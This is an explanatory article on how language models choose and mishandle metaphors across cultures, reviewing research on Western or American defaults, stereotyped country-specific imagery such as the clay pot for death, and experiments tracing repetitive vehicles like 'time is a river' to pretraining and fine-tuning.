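# Cultural bias and misreading in AI-generated metaphors and figurative language

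## How a metaphor carries cultural assumptions

Figurative language, which includes metaphors, similes, idioms and proverbs, is wording whose intended meaning differs from its literal meaning. It depends on shared beliefs about what is familiar, admirable or shameful, so a reader who grew up with other beliefs may miss the meaning or take offence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write figurative language for readers in almost every country, often with no information about them. Most of the theory about how these misreadings happen predates language models and concerns expressions that people wrote or spoke.

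### The parts of a metaphor

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, as in "my lawyer is a shark". A simile makes the comparison explicit, usually with "like" or "as", as in "my lawyer is like a shark". An idiom is a fixed phrase that a newcomer to the language cannot work out from its separate words, such as "spill the beans" (reveal a secret). A proverb is a short traditional saying, usually a whole sentence, that offers advice or a general observation, such as "too many cooks spoil the broth". These categories overlap. That proverb is also a metaphor when it refers to something other than cooking, and many idioms began as metaphors that speakers no longer notice.

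The names for a metaphor's parts go back to the literary critic I. A. Richards, and Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) use them in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* to sort the metaphors that language models write. In "my lawyer is a shark", the tenor is what the metaphor is about, the lawyer, and the vehicle is what the speaker compares it to, the shark. The ground is the quality that the comparison attributes to the tenor, which here might be relentless aggression. An expression also has a connotation, which is the approval, disapproval or feeling it conveys beyond its factual meaning. A client who says "my lawyer is a shark" is probably boasting. If the other side in the case says "her lawyer is a shark", the ground is the same, but the connotation changes from approval to disapproval.

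The reader has to supply both the ground and the connotation, because neither appears in the sentence. In *More about metaphor*, the philosopher Max Black (1977) proposed that a vehicle calls up a system of "current opinions shared by members of a certain speech-community". The reader picks out the opinions that could fit the tenor and builds matching claims about it. Many English speakers believe that sharks detect weakness from far away and attack without mercy, so they infer that the lawyer finds the weak point in the other side's case and shows no mercy in court. They drop the opinions that do not fit, such as that sharks have fins. Black added that nobody can set firm limits to the admissible readings, so even two readers from the same town may understand the lawyer somewhat differently.

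The opinions need not be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Metaphor*, a metaphor often depends on properties that people only pretend the vehicle has, as when someone calls a man a gorilla. A zoologist who knows that gorillas are mostly placid still understands the insult. The reader needs to know the community's stock beliefs, which a textbook on animals may not contain. A reader whose community tells stories of sharks as protective ancestors could follow each of Black's steps correctly and conclude that the lawyer is a kindly guardian.

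Such differences also exist within one culture. In *Metaphors We Live By* (2003, first published in 1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson discuss the metaphor "love is a collaborative work of art". For them, it implied that love takes work, patience and shared goals. Someone who thinks of art as an object for display, or as illusion, could infer from the same words that love exists for others to admire or requires hiding the truth.

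Culture-specific expressions require knowledge that is common in one community and rare outside it. For example, some English phrases depend on the rules of cricket. A shark metaphor is harder to deal with, because readers everywhere know the animal and have no reason to suspect that they are missing anything.

### Metaphors as habits of thought

Lakoff and Johnson argued that people use metaphors to think about abstract things and that figurative phrases reflect this thinking, a view known as conceptual metaphor theory. Their leading example is "argument is war". English speakers attack positions, defend claims and shoot down objections. Lakoff and Johnson stressed that the pattern goes beyond vocabulary, since people in an argument also plan strategies and treat the other person as an opponent. As a thought experiment, and without citing a real case, they described a culture in which people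 regard an argument as a dance and aim for balance and beauty. Members of that culture would behave differently, and an English speaker might not recognise the activity as arguing.

English speakers talk about time as if it were money when they spend, waste, save, invest or budget it. Lakoff and Johnson connected these phrases to the practices of industrial societies, such as hourly wages, hotel room rates and interest on loans, and noted that some cultures do not treat time as a resource at all. A writer who urges readers to "invest" an evening in their children therefore assumes that those readers live in a society that treats time this way. Even nearby languages can differ. The linguist Zoltán Kövecses (2010) reports in *Metaphor and Culture* that Hungarian speakers talk of filling time rather than spending it.

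Kövecses was mainly interested in which metaphors people share across cultures and which they do not. Speakers of English, Mandarin Chinese and Hungarian all describe happiness as being up, although the languages belong to different families and are unlikely to have borrowed the idea from one another. Kövecses thinks the best explanation is bodily, since happy people jump, move about and turn up the corners of their mouths. Similarly, speakers of languages as far apart as English, Japanese, Chinese, Hungarian, Wolof and Zulu describe an angry person as a container under pressure.

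The agreement holds only at that general level, and the details differ between cultures. Yu (2009), in *Metaphorical expressions of anger and happiness in English and Chinese*, found that English speakers describe anger as fire or a fluid, while Chinese speakers describe it as fire or a gas. Kövecses connects the gas to *qi*, the energy that flows through the body in Chinese philosophy and medicine. Japanese speakers have many anger expressions based on *hara*, the belly. Zulu speakers place anger in the heart, which English speakers mostly reserve for love and affection. Communities can also differ in how much they rely on a metaphor. Speakers of Hmong, a language of Laos and Thailand, treat life as a string, and their word for cutting it can also mean to give birth, to die or to kill. Europeans know a similar image from Greek mythology, in which the Fates spin and cut the thread of life,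 but Kövecses finds the metaphor much more clearly present among Hmong speakers.

Anger metaphors can differ between cultures even if bodies are much the same everywhere. Kövecses's explanation is that anger produces several bodily changes at once, among them warmer skin, higher blood pressure and a faster pulse, and that different communities attend to different ones. The emphasis can also change within a single language over time, though the physiology of anger presumably does not. Kövecses cites research on historical English texts in which heat dominated descriptions of anger between 850 and 950, pressure took over later, and the two appeared together from the fourteenth century.

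This evidence comes from linguists' analyses of human speech and writing in a small share of the world's languages. Kövecses and colleagues (2024), in the *Russian Journal of Linguistics*, still treat the balance between universal and local metaphors of anger as unsettled, though they think intensity and control may be dimensions that recur everywhere. The evidence therefore offers only limited practical guidance to someone writing for a worldwide audience. A general idea such as "happiness is up" may be understood across cultures even when a particular phrase for it, such as "on cloud nine", is not.

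Metaphors based on the same general idea can have different connotations. Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann (2026), in *Not all ANIMALs are equal*, compare two English ways of describing immigration as water. A writer who uses "flood" presents immigrants as something that fills a space and must be stopped, while "tide" or "waves" treats the water as a natural feature of the landscape and conveys a more accepting attitude. Whether such wording changes readers' opinions is a separate question, but a reviewer has to look at the exact word as well as the broad comparison.

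### Whether a phrase reveals a thought

Lakoff and Johnson's evidence consisted mostly of phrases, but people can keep using a phrase after they have stopped thinking in the way that produced it. They offer to "show a colleague the ropes" without picturing a ship. Someone who says "I attacked his argument" may likewise be using a second meaning of "attack" without thinking of combat.

The psychologists Keysar, Shen, Glucksberg and Horton (2000) tested this possibility in *Conventional Language* by measuring reading times. If readers think of war when they meet a stock phrase such as "he defended his argument", ideas of war should be fresh in their minds, and they should be quicker to read a following sentence that uses war more inventively. The study found no such speed-up, and Keysar and colleagues concluded that readers do not understand stock metaphors by way of the literal meaning. Thibodeau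 and Durgin, in *Productive figurative communication*, repeated one of the experiments and got the same result. After they redesigned it, however, conventional metaphors did help readers understand new metaphors built on the same idea.

So the effect exists under some conditions, but nobody can assume it for a given phrase. *The Ambiguity of Metaphor*, a paper from the University of Amsterdam, goes further and accepts that people may not understand most metaphors metaphorically. The objection seems right, within limits. "Spend time" doesn't show that an English speaker has a commercial view of life, and it is even weaker evidence about a language model that produces the same words. But the experiments concern readers for whom the phrase is already routine. A newcomer to the language has no stored second meaning and may have to work out the comparison from the beginning, even if the phrase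 is routine for its writer.

### How a language model produces a metaphor

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, usually one of several stages of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. If the collection contains many sentences that compare time to a river, "river" becomes a likely continuation of "time is a". Communities that have published more online contribute more of these patterns.

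The developers then fine-tune the model on example requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to "write a metaphor about time" with a metaphor instead of, for example, more homework questions. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative answers to the same request, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The raters' preferences therefore influence the output. If most raters choose gentle images from nature, the model will produce such images more often for all users.

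To answer a request, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Suppose that after "time is a" the model gives "river" a probability of 0.70, "thief" 0.15, "teacher" 0.08, "loom" 0.04 and all other tokens a combined 0.03. Operators can sharpen or flatten these probabilities with a setting called temperature, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps "river", "thief" and "teacher", which sum to 0.93, so it never picks "loom". Schaeffer and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9 for most of their requests when they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers.

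If a user in Lagos and a user in Oslo send the same English request, the model draws from the same probabilities for both, unless the prompt or the surrounding conversation contains a clue about who the user is.

To compare thousands of such answers, researchers often turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in a simplified example with only two, "time is a river" could be (4, 3), "time is a stream" (3, 4) and "time is a thief" (4, −3). Each list can be drawn as an arrow of length 5. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the lengths. For river and stream that is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and for river and thief it is (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28. Cosine distance is one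 minus the cosine, so it is 0 when two arrows point the same way, 0.04 for river and stream, and 0.72 for river and thief.

Actual distances need a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues report a median cosine of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts, a distance of 0.89. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72, a distance of roughly 0.3, so a fairly small distance may reflect little more than a shared topic and format. A further limit for cultural questions is that the embedding model computes its numbers from the text alone, so "My lawyer is a shark" gets the same numbers whether the reader sees a predator or a guardian.

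### Three separate failures

When a metaphor from a language model goes wrong, the model may have chosen it poorly or mishandled an expression that someone else wrote, or the reader may have misinterpreted it. Studies often measure these problems together. If raters in one country mark a model's proverb as odd, the model may have favoured another country's imagery, got the proverb's meaning wrong, or used it correctly for raters who didn't know it. These problems need different fixes, and each can occur without the others.

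A model's choice of metaphor is biased when it favours one community's viewpoint or passes a judgement that the request did not call for. Suppose a user asks for a neutral paragraph on migration and the model writes of a "flood" of newcomers. The model could define the word if asked, and the reader understands it as English speakers normally do, including the suggestion of danger. The word is a biased choice because it suggests that migration is dangerous when the user asked for a neutral account.

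A model misunderstands an expression when its output gives the expression the wrong meaning. For example, a Zulu speaker might give a model a sentence that places anger in the heart and ask for an English translation. The metaphor is already in the sentence, but the model could follow the English pattern and return a sentence about affection. The speaker, who knows what the original means, would spot the error at once.

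A reader misreads an expression by taking an unintended meaning or connotation from it. Readers can ask a human author what they meant, but they have to judge the intended meaning of a model's output from the prompt and the surrounding passage. The clearest example of a misreading comes from human speech. Lakoff and Johnson describe an Iranian student, newly arrived in Berkeley, who kept hearing the phrase "the solution of my problems". The student pictured a large volume of bubbling liquid containing all of a person's problems, some dissolved and some solid, with catalysts that dissolved one problem while another settled out. The student was badly disappointed to learn that people in Berkeley didn't mean this. Lakoff and Johnson thought the misreading was an insightful view of problems, since it allows for apparently solved problems to come back.

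## Audits of metaphors written for different countries

A biased choice of metaphor is hard to detect in a single answer, because almost any image is defensible on its own. Testing whether a model favours one country's viewpoint requires asking for the same metaphor many times, with and without naming a country, and comparing the results. Chang, Qu and Li (2026) did this in *Metaphors We Compute By* with a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The study is small, and they call it preliminary, but it seems to be the most direct evidence on how AI-written metaphors vary by country.

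### How the audit worked

Chang and colleagues chose five abstract concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) and five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil). For each pair, they asked the model for a "culturally grounded" metaphor associated with the country, in the form "Death is like ...", and told it to avoid tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes. Naming a country so that the model adapts its output is known as cultural prompting. A sixth version of the prompt named no country, to reveal the model's cultural default, the cultural viewpoint its output most resembles when the prompt doesn't indicate a culture.

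Chang and colleagues ran every prompt 20 times, which produced 600 metaphors (strictly speaking, similes). The model wrote all of them in English, so that differences between languages would not distort the comparison. The researchers then turned each sentence into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. They used the embeddings to measure how much the 20 metaphors in each set differed from one another, to map the five concepts for each country, and to test whether metaphors from prompts that named no country were closer to the American ones than to the others.

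### One image for death

Chang and colleagues measured the variety within each set of 20 metaphors by averaging the cosine distance over all 190 pairs. For death, the average was 0.066 in the Indian set and 0.076 in the Chinese set, compared with 0.228 for freedom with no country named. These figures are useful only relative to each other, because another embedding model would give different distances.

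In 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, a clay pot shatters and the air inside it merges with the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, which uses it to explain that the self was never really separate from the rest of reality. Most of the Chinese metaphors describe a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an old idiom that Chinese speakers often use about someone who goes home in old age after a life spent elsewhere.

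The model chose the pot in 85% of the twenty samples, but with so few samples, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 64% and 95% by a standard calculation. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, since a model told to be culturally grounded and avoid tourist clichés might well turn to philosophy and classical idioms. An ordinary user who asks for "a metaphor about death for Indian readers" could get a different mixture.

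The model could draw on other Indian material. Its metaphors for success in India included stepwells (wells with long flights of steps down to the water), hand-loomed textiles and training in ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, and no single image dominated. Models also repeat images when the prompt names no country. A river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined. But the sets with no country named were often more varied than some of the country sets, so naming a country can apparently narrow a model's choices further.

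### How an authentic metaphor becomes a stereotype

The clay pot is an authentic Indian metaphor that a philosophy teacher in Varanasi might use, so a reviewer who saw it once would have little reason to object. But if 1,000 people asked for an Indian metaphor about death and the model kept to the same rate, about 850 of them would receive the pot. One school of Hindu thought would then represent a country where more than 200 million people are not Hindu and many Hindus would choose another image. Each answer is accurate, but together they give a false impression of how Indians talk about death. Individual users can't notice this because each sees only one answer.

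Indian readers have described a similar problem in AI-written stories. In *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), 24 participants in focus groups and surveys read stories that GPT-4 had set in their own regions. One story called filter coffee a staple of every South Indian household. A participant replied that people there drink coffee, but not always filter coffee, and that many prefer tea. Another story dressed schoolchildren in clothes more suitable for a festival. Participants pointed out that such details can be stereotypical without being wrong, and one remarked, "I would say the writer is not from India". *TALES* therefore puts clichés in a separate category from cultural inaccuracies. In the main study, 108 annotators from 71 places in India checked 540 stories from six models. They marked at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, counting language and logic errors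 as well as cultural ones.

The annotators could recognise a cliché in a single story because they knew what else the writer might have mentioned. A reader in Norway lacks that knowledge and may conclude from the clay pot that this is how Indians think of death.

### The map of concepts

For their second analysis, Chang and colleagues used t-SNE, a technique that plots points with many dimensions in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together where possible. They made a separate map of 100 metaphors for each of the six prompt versions. The clusters for the five concepts were more widely spaced on the maps for Brazil and for the prompt that named no country than on the other four. Family and success were close together on several maps, while freedom was usually separate.

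The differences are weak evidence for Chang and colleagues' interpretation that cultural prompting changes how the model organises concepts. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than long distances, and it tends to expand dense groups and contract loose ones, so a wider gap on one map than on another, separately drawn map may mean very little. Distances calculated from the original embeddings would have been a better guide.

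### The test of the cultural default

For the third analysis, Chang and colleagues averaged the 20 embeddings in each set to find its centre. They then checked whether the centre of the set with no country named was closer to the American centre or to another country's. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they used a randomisation test, which shuffles the labels on the data many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles do, researchers conventionally call the result significant and write p < 0.05.

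The table shows which country the default was significantly closer to in each of 20 comparisons (five concepts, each compared across four rival countries). A dash means that neither country was significantly closer.

| Concept | US or Japan | US or China | US or India | US or Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | – | – | US (p < 0.01) | US (p < 0.001) |
| Death | – | US (p < 0.001) | US (p < 0.001) | US (p < 0.001) |
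| Success | Japan (p < 0.05) | – | – | – |
| Family | – | – | – | – |
| Freedom | – | – | US (p < 0.05) | Brazil (p < 0.05) |

The default was significantly closer to the United States in six comparisons and to another country in two. The other 12 showed no significant difference. The default was never significantly closer to the United States than to Japan.

With 20 tests, about one would probably reach p < 0.05 by chance even if there were no real differences. The Bonferroni correction, a common and strict remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The four results with p < 0.001 pass: time against Brazil, and death against China, India and Brazil. Time against India may or may not pass, since Chang and colleagues report only that p was below 0.01. The three weakest results fail, including the only two that favoured another country. The tests were also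 one-sided, meaning that each looked for a difference in one direction, yet the results include differences in both. Counting 40 tests instead of 20 to allow for this lowers the threshold to 0.00125, and the same four results still pass.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for those four, but they may not reflect a cultural viewpoint either. Two of them involve the Indian and Chinese sets for death, in which the model kept repeating itself, and repetition alone can increase the distance between centres. In the simplified embeddings from the previous section, "time is a river" is (4, 3) and "time is a thief" is (4, −3). If the default set and the American set each contain ten rivers and ten thieves, both have their centre at (4, 0), and the distance between them is 0. If a third country's set contains 20 rivers, its centre is (4, 3), and its distance from the default is 0.2. The third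 set contains no image that the others lack, but it is more distant because it is less varied. Something similar could have happened with the clay pot and the leaf. Repetition is a less obvious explanation for the Brazilian results, since Chang and colleagues report no comparable repetition there.

### Whether the default is Western

Chang and colleagues call their finding "Western defaultism", but the United States is the only country that represents the West in the test. Two of the four strongest results compare the United States with Brazil, a largely Christian country that many people would also call Western. The data fit a specifically American default, or one shared by the English-speaking world, at least as well as a Western one.

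*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered more countries and suggests a default towards the English-speaking world. The researchers studied Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They identified patterns of activity inside the model that were typical of statements about each of 22 countries, then checked which country's pattern the model's creative writing most resembled. When the prompt named no country, 33.1% of the answers were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. The list also included France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Greece, so a generally Western default should have favoured them too. The exact percentages deserve some caution because another model, GPT-4.1, wrote some of the statements used to find the country patterns.

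Surveys of values also suggest that one country is a poor substitute for the West. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gave eight models a questionnaire that researchers use to compare national cultures, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. With no country named, five models were closest to the United States, but Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran. When told to answer as people in France would, all eight gave answers closer to the American results than to the French ones. The questionnaire covers work and family rather than metaphor, but the variation between models is a good reason not to generalise from Gemini alone.

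Local objects could also explain the distances. An embedding of a sentence about a stepwell will probably differ from one about a ladder even if both sentences present success as a matter of patient effort. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had five older or smaller models write children's stories for 193 nationalities and trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the text. On stories by GPT-4o mini, the classifier was almost always right. After they hid the 11% of the vocabulary most strongly associated with each nationality, such as names, foods and sports, it did no better than guessing. For the other models, this took hiding 9% to 17%. The remaining text was also more similar across nationalities than the full stories had been. Chang and colleagues did not try removing the objects from their metaphors, which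 would be an easy check.

They also make the broader claim that when the prompt names a country, the model keeps a dominant framework and translates it into local imagery. The default test cannot establish this, because it concerns what the model writes when no country is named. If the default output is far from the Indian set, naming India changed the output a lot. The clay pot even counts against the claim, because although the model's choice was narrow, the image expresses a distinctively Indian idea of what death is rather than an American one.

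Stories provide better support for the translation claim. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, used GPT-4o mini to generate 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The Norwegian stories had fjords and the Palestinian and Israeli ones had olive trees, but most stories from most countries followed the same plot, in which someone in a small town or village revives local traditions by organising the community. The equivalent for metaphors would be a set with different vehicles but the same ground. Researchers would have to sort the metaphors by ground to look for this pattern, which Chang and colleagues did not do.

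Khanuja and colleagues tested prompts that included "I am from" followed by one of the 22 countries. The share of answers closest to the United States fell to 19.8%, and the British share fell to 15.5%. An even split would give each country about 4.5%, so naming a country considerably reduced that model's default but did not remove it.

### Comparisons with human writers

No direct replication of the audit seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, only in English, and without human evaluation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Explanations of Metaphors*, Pedersen et al. (2025) found that models explained Danish metaphors much better when the metaphors also exist in English, so the findings for India and China may not hold for smaller languages.

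The most serious gap is probably the lack of metaphors written by people, because without them nobody can say how much the Indian and American sets should differ. Human differences may be smaller than one would expect. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people in 14 language groups to write the moral of the same 14 stories. Morals from different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.42, and morals from the same language were only 0.011 more similar, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Most of the variation was between individuals. Even so, five of the seven models they tested varied less across languages than people did. The other two were small models whose morals matched human ones poorly.

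Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, made the closest comparison for metaphors. They recruited 644 people, about half of them native English speakers and the rest speakers of 34 other languages, to describe experiences such as their most boring class in the form "It feels like ...". They also had three models answer the same questions in the role of each participant, using details such as age, ethnicity and native language. They measured repetition by how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others, so a higher score means a more repetitive set. Without AI help, native speakers scored 0.421 and non-native speakers 0.398. When models drafted some answers in the participants' own languages and then translated them, the best score was 0.528, from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

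The gap between the model and either group of people was more than four times the gap between the two groups. Raising the temperature made the other two models' output more varied, but the variety levelled off below the human range. Only one setting went beyond that plateau, and at that setting about one word in seven from GPT-4o mini was gibberish. Seeing a model's ideas also made people's metaphors more alike. Participants who received suggested metaphors from GPT-4o scored 0.457 if they were native speakers and 0.451 if they were not, which was no longer a significant difference. When participants invented their own metaphors and used the model only to help explain them, most of the variety remained. However, Dong and Yakura measured variety rather than cultural fit, and all their raters were native English speakers, who could hardly judge whether a metaphor would seem natural in Arabic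 or Polish.

More distance from the default is not always better. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) compared recipes by eight models with human adaptations of the same dishes. People generally changed a dish more when the two cultures were further apart, but on most measures the models did not. In one example, human cooks combined Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients in a Jamaican couscous, while the model used mostly Jamaican ones and kept little of the original. A metaphor stuffed with local objects might similarly look like a successful adaptation on an embedding measure because it is far from the default.

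Human judges might not notice a lack of variety. Wu and Piper also asked readers to choose between pairs of morals in the readers' own languages, and collected more than 2,100 choices. Readers slightly favoured human morals from their own culture over those from elsewhere, but they preferred GPT-4o's morals to both.

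## Experiments on why models repeat the same metaphors

The clay pot in Chang and colleagues' audit came from a prompt that named India, but models also repeat a few images when the prompt names no country. Several research groups have measured this repetition and tried to find the stage of training that produces it. They worked almost entirely in English, and most of their experiments involved no readers, so the results are more directly relevant to repetition than to culture.

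### One river, not two clusters

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, chose 100, and had each of 25 models answer them 50 times. The average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same self-help motto word for word.

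In their best-known example, they asked models for a metaphor involving time. They plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They made the plot with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of embeddings varies most. It showed only the top two directions, so answers that differ in other ways could land on the same spot.

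Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models repeat themselves but reject the claim that their metaphors form two clusters. They compared their own 750 time metaphors, mostly from newer models, with the 2,150 from the original project. The top two embedding directions captured less than a fifth of the variation in the original answers. They then had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read the answers and name each metaphor's vehicle, which avoided embeddings. The table shows the percentage of answers that used each of several main vehicles. The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.

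| Vehicle | 750 newer answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Currency | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Train | 4.1% | 1.6% |

The weaver was not one of the two most common vehicles in either set. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording Schaeffer and colleagues criticise, and the plot's caption refers to "two visually prominent regions".

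### The effective number of vehicles

Schaeffer and colleagues report the effective number of vehicles, which is the number of equally common vehicles that would be as varied as the real set. They use this measure because a plain count would treat a vehicle that appears once as equal to one that appears 600 times. The effective number is e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p is the Shannon entropy and p is each vehicle's share.

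Suppose that 80% of answers use a river, 10% a thief and 10% a weaver. The river contributes −0.8 × ln 0.8 = 0.179 to the entropy, and the other two contribute −0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.230 each. The total is 0.639, so the effective number of vehicles is e^0.639, or about 1.9. Two vehicles with half the answers each would give exactly 2. These effective numbers are almost the same, although only the first set has a dominant vehicle, so readers also need the largest share to see whether one vehicle dominates.

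The effective number for the 750 newer answers was 6.23, but it was raised by 132 answers, all from five of the models, that offered a list of metaphors instead of one. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1% and the effective number fell to 1.86. Similarly, the effective number for the original answers fell from 7.11 to 2.05 without one model that tended to brainstorm. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that there is no second cluster, but a user who asks for one metaphor and gets one will see even less variety than the two-cluster description implied.

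### The missing human comparison

Answers about time are also unusually repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics, and in samples of 100 answers the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time, compared with 24% for food and 23% for nature. Only "change" had a higher share.

More broadly, Schaeffer and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues had no suitable standard for how similar answers should be, since a shared topic and format already raise cosine similarity. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% had a cosine similarity above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, using a sampling method intended to increase variety. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but less than the original figures suggest.

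Nobody knows how often people would compare time to a river when asked for a metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small crowdsourced pilot, but abandoned it because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the submissions. Dong and Yakura compared models with people, but they asked about boring classes and messy rooms rather than time.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", and compared 20 categories with lists that American undergraduates had written around 2004. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of the students' first answers. Across the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, with one vote per model, and 8.9 for students. Unlike the models, the students listed as many examples as they could. Still, the gap is so large that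 models probably don't just reproduce human habits, at least for single words.

### Prompting for diversity

When their sampling method failed, Jiang and colleagues concluded that better training would have to be part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that no one had shown that the method increased variety, and they tested an easier approach, rewording the request in five ways for all 12 topics and 15 models. One version asked for "a creative metaphor", another told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, and a third told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else.

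All five rewordings made the answers more varied on most embedding measures. The poet version did best, raising the effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings spread) from 44 to 120. The answers were about a quarter shorter than usual, so extra length can't explain the gain.

The effect on ideas was less clear. Among answers that Claude Fable 5 could assign to a common idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34% with the poet prompt. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. Many more answers also fitted no common idea, and these could be original metaphors or odd ones. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so a writer who uses such a prompt still has to check that the metaphors make sense.

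Asking for something unusual can also produce a new standard answer. When Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Both are ordinary fruits in Malaysia and Thailand. The prompt increased the variety a little, but the answers seem suited to a reader who finds Southeast Asian food exotic.

### Fine-tuning experiments on vehicles

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) compared models at different stages of training to find where the repetition begins. They used two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. Each copy answered each of Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests 50 times.

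The answers were already similar after fine-tuning, before any preference training. For the two OLMo models, the average cosine was 0.79 and 0.81 after fine-tuning, and preference training added only about 0.03. Fortier and colleagues concluded that the repetition began during fine-tuning or earlier. The Tülu models fit this conclusion less well. Their averages were 0.71 and 0.73 after fine-tuning, close to what Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, and preference training raised them to 0.80 and 0.82. In those models, preference training seems to have caused much of the repetition.

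Jiang and colleagues' results suggest how preference training might lead models to repeat metaphors. They collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, which are programs that grade answers during this training. The scores and ratings agreed less on answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scored "time is a river" above "time is a thief" when people considered them equally good, it would train the language model to prefer the river metaphor.

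To separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining, Fortier and colleagues next fine-tuned a model themselves. They started with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that had only been pretrained. Their training set contained 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]". None of the 30 metaphors used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the vehicles that later proved common for those topics.

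Learning the format was enough to make the model repeat certain vehicles. It most often compared time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Its metaphors for hope varied more, with a compass slightly more common than the rest. On average, the most common vehicle appeared in 39% of a topic's metaphors. These vehicles didn't come from the training examples, so the preference for them probably came from pretraining. However, Claude wrote the 30 training metaphors, so the model may have picked up some of a finished chatbot's style from them.

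Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each test topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the vehicle that was already most common, that vehicle's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common vehicle, that vehicle's share reached only 1% to 12%. They also tried implausible food metaphors, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The model did not pick up any of these, and 48% of its metaphors for time still used a river. This is surprising because the test prompt was identical to the one in the training example, and the model had gone through the training set 14 times.

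The model did learn the implausible time metaphor once Fortier and colleagues put five to seven copies of it into the training set. So their summary, that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it, is too strong. Fine-tuning can introduce a new vehicle, but an unfamiliar one needs more examples than a familiar one. Seven copies are under 1% of this small training set, and nobody has tested how many a commercial model would need.

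### Evidence that pretraining is the origin

The most direct evidence comes from base models with no fine-tuning. These models only continue text, so Fortier and colleagues gave three of them the beginning of a sentence to complete. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the answers were fairly varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added in front, as a chatbot might begin, Llama 3.1 answered with a river 87% of the time, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 answered with a thief 85% and 76% of the time.

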